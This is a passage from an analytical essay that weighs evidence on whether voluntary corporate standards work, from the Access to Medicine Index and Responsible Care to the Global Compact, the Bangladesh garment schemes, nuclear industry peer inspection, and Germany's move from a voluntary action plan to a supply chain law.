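Technopolis Group, a consultancy, evaluated the Index in 2016. A reference group independent of the Access to Medicine Foundation commissioned the study and approved its method. The Foundation's *How the Access to Medicine Index inspires stronger action by pharma companies* (2016) reports that Technopolis mainly interviewed representatives of ranked and unranked drug companies, along with people from other organisations. Technopolis also studied five ranked companies in depth, chosen to cover different positions and regions.

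Technopolis proposed that the Index could influence companies through learning, competition for rank, or pressure from outsiders such as investors and campaigners. It found the clearest effect in learning. Companies used the Index to see what their competitors were doing and to discuss gaps in their own strategies. Senior managers at several companies wanted a better rank, and an unexpectedly low one had sometimes been a "wake-up call". Praise and criticism from civil society looked more promising than pressure from investors or regulators.

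These findings are plausible, but they rest largely on what companies say about their own motives. A manager might overstate the Index's influence to please an organisation that will rank the company again, or understate it to make the access programme look like the company's own idea. Interviews with unranked companies could have helped separate the Index's influence from other pressures, but the Foundation's account of the study does not compare the two groups. Paul Engel, who chaired the reference group, conceded that isolating the Index's impact was "particularly challenging". *Independent evaluation of the Access to Medicine Index (summary)* (2016), by the consultancy Technopolis Group, concludes that the Index sped up existing activities and inspired new ones.

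Later examples are more specific. Pam Cheng, an executive vice president at AstraZeneca, says that the 2024 edition identified late-stage access planning as something to improve and that the company then raised its coverage from 80% to 90%. This is good evidence that the Index affected policy, because she names the recommendation, the response and the size of the change.

Claus Runge, a senior executive at Bayer, credited the Access to Medicine Foundation with inspiring the company's ideas about business models for poorer countries. Bayer then created a unit to supply more than 50 countries where it has no legal entity. The Foundation reports that this unit reached 68 million women in 2025, but some of these users may already have been getting Bayer's contraceptives through the United Nations Population Fund.

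The Foundation bases its case that it influenced Pfizer mainly on the order of events. In 2021 it recommended that Pfizer improve access in low-income countries to a breast cancer drug and an antibiotic. In 2022 Pfizer included both drugs in a new programme to supply 45 lower-income countries on a not-for-profit basis. But the programme covered all of Pfizer's patented medicines and vaccines, far more than the Foundation had asked for, so Pfizer must have had other reasons too. The whole industry was also facing criticism at the time over unequal access to Covid-19 vaccines. By 2024 Pfizer had signed agreements with ten countries, and in 2025 the programme reached nearly 800,000 patients.

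Governments also put pressure on drug companies. Medicines Law & Policy's *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines* examined compulsory licences that governments considered but did not carry out. In nearly half of these cases, the government stopped because the company had offered a voluntary licence, a lower price or a donation. These offers can raise a company's score in the Index, even though the company made them because it was at risk of losing its monopoly.

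Research partners may also have contributed to the rise in access planning. According to the Access to Medicine Foundation, 95% of late-stage projects that a company develops with an access-oriented partner have an access plan. If projects without such a partner had stayed at 20%, roughly the 2018 level for all projects, partners would have to be involved in about two-thirds of all late-stage projects for the overall share to reach 69%. This seems unlikely, since cancer products make up about half of all candidates in clinical trials and access-oriented partners work mostly on infectious diseases. Many companies therefore probably began planning without pressure from a partner. The Foundation's advice may be one reason, because it recommended this kind of planning in 2018 and the number of companies with a framework rose from one to 17 in six years.

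### The return of US$57 per dollar

In 2024 the Foundation commissioned a second kind of evaluation from Open Consultants, a Berlin firm. The firm interviewed more than 80 people, reviewed documents and modelled the costs and benefits of the Foundation's work. Of 75 people who answered a question about the relevance of the Foundation's work on access, 97% agreed that it was highly relevant. 90% of interviewees thought the Foundation had made a significant contribution to access in poorer countries. Such high approval is not surprising, because these are the views of companies, investors, donors and others who work with the Foundation.

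Open Consultants modelled five types of product from six companies, chosen partly because a Foundation report had usable figures on the number of patients they reached. The consultants assumed that the companies would meet their own targets and so reach 808 million patients, which could avert 2.6 million deaths by 2030. They estimated a return of US$57 for every dollar invested in the Foundation.

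That return depends on how much of the benefit the Foundation caused. A company needs factories, staff, buyers and often donor money to reach millions of patients with a vaccine, and it might have reached many of them without any ranking. The published executive summary does not include the share of the benefit attributed to the Foundation in the model.

The return is the Foundation's share of the benefit divided by its cost. If the model credits the Foundation with the whole benefit and its true share is 10%, the return falls to US$5.70 per dollar spent. The Foundation would break even with a share of about 1.8% (1/57), or about 0.18% if the model already credits it with only 10%. A small organisation could easily exceed either share, so the evaluation gives donors some reason to think the Foundation is worth its modest budget. It does not show whether the Foundation caused about 1% or 50%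 of the improvement.

The consultants call their result an underestimate because it covers only five product types. Leaving out other benefits does lower the estimate, but assuming that companies will deliver all the extra access they have promised raises it. If the companies deliver only half, and deaths averted fall in proportion, the return drops to about US$28.

### The critics' case and the Foundation's answers

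Milsom and colleagues reviewed all eight editions of the Index published between 2008 and 2022 and concluded that nobody had evaluated its effect on access to medicines. The Foundation declined to comment on their analysis, but some of its later changes to the method address their points.

Their first objection is that outsiders cannot check the scores. The Foundation doesn't publish the data behind them, so nobody else can recalculate GSK's 4.06. It is also unclear what the researchers do when a company's answer conflicts with another source. Small errors could matter, since two points on one governance indicator can decide first place. Companies might share less if the Foundation published everything, but it could still release the score for each indicator with a short reason.

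Milsom and colleagues also argue that the standards are too easy. In 2022 a company could earn the top score for licensing with a single non-exclusive licence for a relevant product. An access strategy could earn points even if it covered only one country. For several indicators, a company could score well by presenting a few good examples, whatever it did elsewhere. They suspected that the Foundation adjusted an indicator when many companies did badly on it but left it alone when many did well.

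The Foundation has partly answered that last complaint. Its method for 2024 treated a cluster of high scores as a sign that an indicator might be too easy. For 2026, it removed the indicator on company-wide access strategies and the one on commitments to plan access during research, an area where several companies had already made progress. It now tracks whether companies carry out those policies. In 2024, it also raised the weight of licensing from 2.5% to 4.5%. Milsom and McCoy judged that most of the 2024 changes made the standards only slightly stricter, and that a few indicators, including the one on trade policy and patents, became less demanding.

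The most serious objection is that the 2022 edition did not measure patients' access. It had no indicator for the price patients paid or whether a clinic had the drug. In 2024 the Foundation added an indicator on how companies measure and report patient reach, the number of people who get their products, and two indicators on the results of access strategies. Together the three made up 9.5% of the total.

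Milsom and McCoy welcomed the change but found that these indicators mostly reward good reporting. The indicators do not appear to score how ambitious a company's goals are, how well it counts patients, or whether the number is growing. If they don't, a company that reaches one million patients and documents them carefully could score higher than one that reaches 50 million and reports badly.

For 2026 the Access to Medicine Foundation asked for more detailed counts of patients reached. Its *Best practices identified in the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* presents Novartis's methods for measuring and reporting patient reach, and Sanofi's publication of results by country, as examples for other companies to copy. Better counts would make future studies easier, but they cannot show whether a patient could afford the drug without hardship or would have got it anyway. The Kenyan trial of Novartis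 Access needed a comparison group to find that out.

Milsom and colleagues also think the Index leaves out conduct that works against access. It covers lobbying for stricter patent rules but omits payments to politicians and patient groups and lobbying against price controls, both of which Hunt's 2008 guidelines asked companies to disclose. A company with a generous donation programme could therefore rank highly while spending heavily to keep prices up elsewhere. The 2022 edition's special report on Covid-19 did not mention the industry's lobbying against sharing vaccine patents. The critics worry that a favourable ranking may persuade governments that they do not need to regulate.

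Milsom and colleagues also question the Foundation's independence. Some of its funders own shares in companies it ranks. The Wellcome Trust holds shares in Roche, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and Stewart Investors holds shares in Roche. Several senior staff used to work in the industry, and drug companies were the largest group consulted on the 2024 method, at 21%. These ties are a reason to want published data, but they do not show that a funder or a company influenced a score. Johnson & Johnson's fall to 13th place suggests that having a shareholder among the Foundation's funders does not protect a company from a bad result.

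### What the Foundation can take credit for

The evidence supports giving the Foundation some credit for changes in policy, above all for the spread of access planning during research. Only one company was doing this when the Foundation asked for it, most companies followed within six years, and an executive has described changing company plans in response. The Foundation's influence on board responsibility and measurable goals is harder to establish because investors and campaigners were asking for them too.

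The evidence that the Index changed company practice is a handful of cases in which companies or the Foundation link a programme to it. The most convincing is Bayer's unit for poorer countries, because a Bayer executive made the link himself. Slow movement on prices, registration and licensing suggests that the Index has had less effect where change costs companies more. It could have kept these areas from getting worse, but nobody has shown that it did. No study has isolated any effect of the Index on outcomes.

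The Foundation could test the effect of its advice directly and at little expense. In every edition it gives each company a list of opportunities to improve. It could draw up ten for each of the 20 companies, publish a random half, and withhold the other 100 for two years. If companies acted on 30 of the published opportunities and 20 of the unpublished ones, publication would account for about ten of the 30. With groups that small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten even if publication had no effect. The same rates over three editions, with 300 opportunities in each group, would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The Foundation would have to hold back some good advice, and its staff would have to avoid raising it in meetings with companies.

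Researchers could test the effect of the Index as a whole by using changes in the countries it covers. The 2024 edition added Jamaica, Jordan, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and St Lucia, which gave ranked companies a new reason to register products there. Researchers could use regulators' records to compare how many new medicines the 20 ranked companies and unranked companies registered in those countries before and after 2024.

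This difference-in-differences comparison would account for national shocks such as Lebanon's economic crisis, as long as they affected both groups equally. Five small or medium-sized markets might produce too few registrations for a firm answer, so it would help to include countries added earlier, since the Index grew from 88 countries in 2008 to 108 in 2022.

Registration records do not depend on what companies choose to report, but a registered drug may still be too expensive or out of stock. Researchers would also need to visit clinics and households, as they did in Kenya, starting before a country enters the Index.

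## Do monitoring and penalties make the difference?

The Access to Medicine Foundation cannot fine or expel the drug companies it ranks, and on the club view that is why they moved faster on plans than on prices. Voluntary schemes in other industries allow a better test of this idea than the Index does, because some firms joined and others did not, and in a few cases the law required both groups to report the same data.

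### Responsible Care and the companies outside it

The chemical industry's reputation suffered after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company could damage a careful one's reputation. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme in which all its members had to take part.

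Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described what a company should have in place but left the results to the company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. No outsider had to check compliance. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

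King and Lenox could measure results because larger American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a scheme. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and subtracted that figure from what it did emit:

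relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive figure was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox tracked the average figure for each firm's plants over time.

The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that stayed out. Members' relative emissions also improved by 0.045 less per year than those of non-members, a small gap given that yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.40. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, they could no longer distinguish the gap from zero.

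King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the scheme began. After 1990, non-members cut their total emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' cuts sped up by only about 2 points. They suggest that the scheme may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution among non-members, and comparing members with them understates its effect. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the scheme would have looked very successful.

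Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They had explained their doubts about the first study in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The first study's check for fixed differences between firms relied on the few that joined or left after the scheme began. The study also used a measure of yearly output that plants report very inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

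Their larger concern was a selection effect, because firms that struggle to cut pollution may be the ones that join. They therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed it to clean up. Any difference in pollution between the Louisiana plant and similar plants outside the scheme is then probably due to membership.

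By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

The method fails if pressure on one plant affects pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the calculation would wrongly attribute the increase there to Responsible Care. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In their draft, which used fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in some tests and no reliable effect in others. In that draft's raw data, the same measure fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at other plants. The conclusion that membership made pollution worse therefore depends on the correction for who joined. Both versions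 of the paper, and King and Lenox's study, support the weaker conclusion that the scheme did not cut its members' pollution on average.

### What outside auditors added

The industry replied that its critics were describing an old scheme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a spokesman said a modern management system had replaced the codes. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, also announced that independent auditors would have to certify each member.

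Under the new rules described in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete an audit of its headquarters and plants by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting failures, but the rules did not limit its emissions.

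This change lets researchers compare the same plants before and after checking began. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and used difference-in-differences, with chemical plants outside the scheme as the comparison group. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same method to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

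*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) reports the opposite, citing an early version of the emissions study as showing that members began to pollute less than non-members once the audits started. But the December 2013 draft already reported that members' plants still emitted more than other plants and that certification had not changed how fast their emissions were falling.

These results do not prove that the audits had no effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have made improvements before 2005, which the method would count as part of the baseline. The audits may also have had little to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

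The compliance inequality suggests another reason. Auditors raised the chance of detecting a company without a proper management system, but they did little to raise the penalty, because the association had never expelled a company for non-compliance. A company with a good system had nothing to fear from auditors, even if its emissions were high.

Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard on which the Council modelled its certification, disagree. The two that Vidovic and colleagues single out as the most systematic, one of them by Potoski and Prakash, found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. A third found that certification was a sign to outsiders that a company was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Berliner and Prakash cite another, of British plants, in which certification did not improve compliance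 with regulations. ISO 14001 may sometimes look better than Responsible Care partly because plants mostly choose it, whereas the Council imposed audits on every member, including reluctant ones. If so, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 is a selection effect.

### Cheap and costly improvements in the Global Compact

The UN Global Compact checks its members less than Responsible Care did even at the start. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive, and the Compact does not verify the progress reports members must then file. Outsiders can complain about "systematic and egregious abuses", but the Compact's website lists neither the complaints nor their results. Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, defended this approach in 2010, saying that the Compact makes no judgments and had deliberately made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could join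 and learn from others.

Berliner and Prakash tested whether they did learn. They followed 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined. To measure conduct, they used ratings from KLD, a firm that advised investors on companies' social and environmental records. KLD's analysts listed each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a recent controversy over labour standards at suppliers. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to fix.

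Companies that joined gained about 1.1 more strengths than other companies over the same years, but they also gained about 0.5 more concerns. That is a large increase, since 83% of all companies in the sample had no concerns. When Berliner and Prakash compared members with non-members of similar size, profits and industry, the increase in concerns was between a third and a half smaller, but it did not disappear.

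Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, checked KLD's environmental ratings against official records. Companies with more KLD concerns had polluted more in the past and polluted slightly more in later years. KLD strengths did not predict pollution or violations. For environmental ratings, this supports the distinction between cheap and costly improvements, but it does not show that KLD's human rights ratings are equally sound.

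One weakness of the study is that it includes only 42 members. These companies also had more concerns than others before they joined, and Berliner and Prakash think that some joined to repair a damaged reputation. If a company joins while a scandal is building and the scandal breaks a year later, the method counts it as an effect of joining. Matching companies on size, profits and industry does not solve this problem, because two companies can be alike in all three when only one is heading for a scandal. Greater scrutiny of members could also produce more recorded concerns, but Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members were no more likely than others to get adequate scrutiny of their concerns.

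Membership does seem to affect how companies respond to allegations. Thrall (2021) finds that members of the Compact are significantly more likely than non-members to answer human rights allegations in public. He argues that the UN's legitimacy makes a public answer less risky for their reputation. Such an answer is useful to the people who made the allegation, though it is much easier than fixing the problem.

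### Companies that never asked for a rating

KLD chose which companies to rate, mostly by stock market value, and the companies promised nothing. This avoids the problem of firms joining a scheme because they already behave well or are in trouble. The penalty for a bad rating came from investors, who could use KLD's ratings to decide which shares to avoid.

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies, using an expansion in the agency's coverage. The newly rated companies got their first environmental ratings because of the agency's decision, not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest reaction from poorly rated companies, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. According to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015), poorly rated companies later cut their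 toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. The law requires companies to report these emissions, so, unlike with the Index's scores, a company could not improve its result by answering a questionnaire more fully.

Part of the improvement might have happened without the ratings. As King and Lenox point out, a company that has an accidental release one year will have high emissions that year and probably lower ones the next, even if its managers do nothing. If KLD gave bad ratings after bad years, some of the later fall in emissions was a return to normal. Comparing rated companies with unrated ones corrects for this only if the unrated companies had equally bad years.

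A later study by Sharkey and Bromley found that a rated company cut its emissions more when more of its peers were rated too. If ratings also lead unrated companies in the same industry to cut emissions, comparing rated with unrated companies understates the effect of ratings.

Companies that the ratings agency KLD rated as generous then cut their charitable giving by about 25%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). KLD gave this rating to companies that donated at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits, and one of its founders hoped that the rest would give more to earn it. A company well above the threshold could give less and keep the rating, and one known for generosity may have felt free to spend the money elsewhere. Rating companies on a single threshold may therefore reduce the effort of those that have passed it.

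### Two schemes for Bangladesh's garment factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies responded with two schemes. More than 200 companies, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding contract with two global union federations. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies led and no union signed.

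The schemes treated factories in much the same way. Both sent engineers to inspect buildings, wiring and fire exits, published the results, and required members to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. For a factory that depended on export orders, this was a far heavier penalty than any that members of Responsible Care or the Global Compact faced.

Under the Accord, the unions could take a clothing company to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They did this twice and settled both cases, one of them for more than $2 million. They had no such power over members of the Alliance.

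Both schemes eventually reported that factories had completed around nine in ten of the repairs inspectors requested. The similar figures suggest that the threat of lost orders mattered more to factory owners than the legal form of the agreement between the buyers. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because each scheme counted its own repairs, some factories supplied members of both, and campaigners' repeated comparisons with the Accord may have pushed the Alliance to work harder. The binding contract may also have had its main effect on the buyers, by making it harder for them to leave or stop paying when public attention faded.

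The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial with the Alliance (*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, 2024). Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many did not have a working one. When the Alliance began to enforce the rule, Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 factories would be subject to enforcement first. Those factories followed the law more closely than the others, and their indicators of physical safety improved slightly. She found no sign that their productivity suffered.

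Because factories were assigned at random, this trial is the clearest evidence that outside enforcement can change practice in supplier factories. It does not test the Alliance as a whole, because the factories in both groups were already under its inspections and already risked losing orders. It measures the effect of enforcing one more rule on factories that had good reason to take the Alliance seriously. Some of the gains were in what the committees did, and it would take a much larger study to show whether fewer workers were hurt.

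### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they believed another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Members promised to meet INPO's standards for running a plant. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants visit and grade each site, usually about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives, and the companies' mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

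A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs INPO's inspectors and can close a plant. INPO usually keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it has twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The main account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees. King and Lenox cite Rees as finding that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also listed ways INPO differs from Responsible Care: it has fewer members, regulation shielded them from much of the competition that tempts firms to cut corners, and the Commission served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

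A case study like this can show how a scheme works. The shutdown is direct evidence that a bad assessment could have consequences, and interviews can show that managers knew it. It is much harder to show how much safer INPO made the plants. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave this problem as a reason to study the chemical industry, since nearly all firms in other concentrated industries tend to adopt a scheme at the same time. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors every year.

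Counting serious accidents does not help much either, because they are so rare. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. They would average one accident a decade, and the chance of a decade with none would be about 37%. If INPO had halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 61%, so a decade without accidents is only weak evidence that INPO reduced the risk. Researchers can instead count smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns. These became much rarer after the early 1980s, but stricter regulation could also explain that.

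### Where practice changed and where it did not

| Scheme | Who checked | What a failing company risked | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before audits | The company itself | Expulsion, which never happened | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Outside auditors | Expulsion, which never happened | No detectable effect |
| Global Compact | Nobody | Removal for not filing a report | More policies and programmes, and more recorded harm |
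| KLD's environmental ratings | The rating agency | Investors' disapproval | Larger cuts in emissions at poorly rated firms |
| Accord and Alliance | Engineers working for the scheme | Loss of export orders | Most repairs reported as done; small safety gains in a trial |
| INPO | Staff of other companies | Higher insurance costs, closure by the regulator | Probably safer plants, with no comparison group |

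Responsible Care added outside checking and emissions did not respond, so checking alone does not explain which schemes changed practice. Practice changed more where the checkers looked at physical conditions, such as cracked columns, fire doors or tonnes of emissions, and where someone with power over the company's income or licence acted on what they found. In Bangladesh that was the buyer, and in the nuclear industry it was the insurer and the regulator. A trade association is badly placed to act against its members because it depends on their fees, and King and Lenox add that competition law often limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

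Andrew King reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He thinks effective schemes rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He also says his research helped the Responsible Care programme achieve its promise, but the later studies of its audits give little support for that.

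The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The schemes that failed are the best measured, because chemical plants have to report their emissions. The schemes with the heaviest penalties arose after disasters, when companies had strong reasons to change quickly, so the disasters may explain some of their success. Neither INPO nor the Bangladesh schemes as a whole had a proper comparison group.

Several results do not fit the view that penalties make the difference. In the EPA's 33/50 programme, companies pledged to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995 and faced no penalty if they fell short. A 1999 study found that members cut their emissions more than other companies did. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) later found no link between joining and the fall in emissions, so the programme may not be an exception.

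The second case comes from the Global Compact. Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, compared listed and privately owned companies. Private companies had significantly fewer harmful incidents after they joined, while listed companies did not. Both groups had the same rules, so monitoring cannot explain the difference. Li and Wu think the best explanation is conflict between shareholders and other stakeholders. A private company's owner can decide to spend money on keeping a promise, whereas a listed company's managers answer to investors who may object. This result also limits what we can conclude from Berliner and Prakash's study, which covered only listed companies.

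Responsible Care's record on accidents is the hardest case to explain. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before the outside audits began. They found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The same researchers also found that the scheme raised pollution in the same industry over the same years.

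The size of the effect is in doubt. Matching members with similar non-members, instead of using instrumental variables, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The study also reports that accidents of the kinds the codes address fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the fall in all accidents. That could happen only if other accidents rose or if the two estimates cover different plants. The main method also assumes that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading firms to join, but a company that rebuilds a plant to cut its emissions may make it safer as well.

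Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. A scheme without penalties could plausibly have worked here because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own staff and stops its production, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that learns from other members how to prevent explosions therefore gains by acting on the advice, whether or not anybody checks.

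## Do voluntary standards lead to binding law or delay it?

When a government writes a voluntary standard into law, it can attach heavier penalties than any trade association can. Defenders of soft law expect governments to do this often, because a voluntary standard gives lawmakers ready-made wording and shows them which companies ignore it. Critics expect voluntary schemes to pre-empt regulation. Governments have passed a wave of laws based on the UN Guiding Principles and have since retreated from that legislation.

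### How due diligence became law

France was the first to legislate. Members of its parliament proposed a law in 2013, after the Rana Plaza collapse, and parliament passed a version of it in 2017. Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide must publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. If a company does not, a union or campaign group can give it formal notice and, three months later, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The original text also included fines of up to €10 million, or three times that if someone was harmed. Vague duties may suit a voluntary standard, but France's Constitutional Council found these too vague to punish and struck out the fines.

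Germany passed its supply chain act in 2021. From 2023 it covered companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 those with at least 1,000. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) checks compliance and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. The act gives victims no new right to damages. In 2024 the EU adopted a due diligence directive, which member states had to turn into national law.

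| Step in the UN Guiding Principles | France, 2017 | Germany, 2021 | EU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitment | Published plan | Policy statement | Due diligence policy |
| Finding harm | Risk map, regular supplier assessments | Yearly risk analysis | Mapping, then closer study of the riskiest areas |
| Acting on it | Steps to reduce risks | Prevention and remedy | Prevention, ending and repair of harm |
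| Tracking | Monitoring of results | Yearly review | Yearly review |
| Reporting | Public account of the plan | Yearly public report | Yearly public statement |
| Complaints | Alert system agreed with unions | Complaints procedure | Complaints procedure |

Nearly every due diligence step in the voluntary standards carried over into law, but the laws apply more narrowly. All three bind only large companies. The German act also normally requires a company to examine only its own operations and direct suppliers, unless it has specific indications of abuse further down the supply chain.

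The resemblance does not prove that the principles caused the laws. In France, the factory collapse probably created much of the political will, and the principles helped lawmakers decide what to require. The German government, however, set companies a test based on the principles and promised a law if they failed it.

### The German company survey

In December 2016 the German cabinet adopted a national action plan (NAP) to implement the UN Guiding Principles. It asked companies to introduce five elements of due diligence: a policy statement, a procedure for finding harm, measures to prevent harm, reporting and a complaints procedure. According to the Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020), the target was for at least half of companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees to have built these elements into their business by 2020. If the target was missed,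 the government would consider further action, possibly including legislation. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised to legislate if a review found voluntary commitment insufficient.

Germany's Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) hired a consortium led by the audit firm EY, which interviewed 30 companies in 2018 to develop its questions and then surveyed random samples in 2019 and 2020. The 2020 survey was decisive. According to the ministry's German-language interim report, *Zwischenbericht Erhebungsphase 2020* (2020), 7,396 companies were large enough to be included. The consortium contacted 2,254 of them, and 455 (20%) completed the online questionnaire.

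The researchers compared each company's answers with one another and with public information such as press coverage and its policy statement, and asked the company about contradictions. A company passed only if it met all five elements or gave a good enough reason for falling short.

| Element | Companies that met it in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Policy statement | 38–45% |
| Procedure for finding harm | 20–24% |
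| Measures to prevent harm | 21–25% |
| Reporting | 59–63% |
| Complaints procedure | 56–58% |
| All five | 13–17% |

The ranges come from four ways of weighting the sample to match the full population. The figures for reporting and complaints are probably too generous. Forum Menschenrechte (2020), a network of German human rights groups, argued that a company that does not know its risks cannot take suitable measures or report on them properly. The consortium acknowledged that it could judge the later elements only to a limited extent when a company had no adequate risk analysis.

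A looser test would not have changed the result, although a business association could fairly object that the all-or-nothing test counted a company with four good elements out of five as a failure. Including the further 10–12% of companies that were "on the right track" brings the total to 28% at most. At least three-quarters of companies would have failed any test that required a proper procedure for finding harm.

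Even allowing for the low response rate, half of the contacted companies are very unlikely to have passed. About 59% of non-respondents would have had to be compliant, and non-respondents were clearly less likely than respondents to have a public human rights policy. The interim report concluded that the true pass rate was no higher than the published range and might be lower.

The threat of a law also seems to have done little to speed companies up. The 2019 pass rate was 17–19%, and the Foreign Office attributes the lower 2020 figure to better data for weighting, not a real decline. The two surveys were only a few months apart, which left little time for change, but the incentive was also weak. Each of the 7,396 companies could raise the national pass rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, so its own effort would not decide whether the law came. If too few companies passed, the law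 would apply to all of them, and a company that did nothing in the meantime faced no penalty of its own.

Ministers Hubertus Heil and Gerd Müller said the coalition's promise now applied, and Chancellor Angela Merkel backed a law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Bundestag's research service describes the resulting bill as an attempt to make the action plan's core elements compulsory. Parliament passed it less than a year after the survey results came out.

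This is the best-documented case of a voluntary standard becoming binding law, and it depended on choices that governments rarely make. The government had published a numerical target, paid outsiders to measure progress towards it and committed itself in writing to act on the result. Even so, the ministries supervising the survey had to approve its method unanimously, and their disagreements delayed the 2019 round by about three months.

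In the same case, the voluntary approach also delayed binding law. The government waited four years for companies to volunteer, and the act took effect only in 2023. If half of the companies had passed, the promise to legislate would probably have lapsed, and up to 3,700 large employers could have continued without adequate due diligence.

### The retreat since 2024

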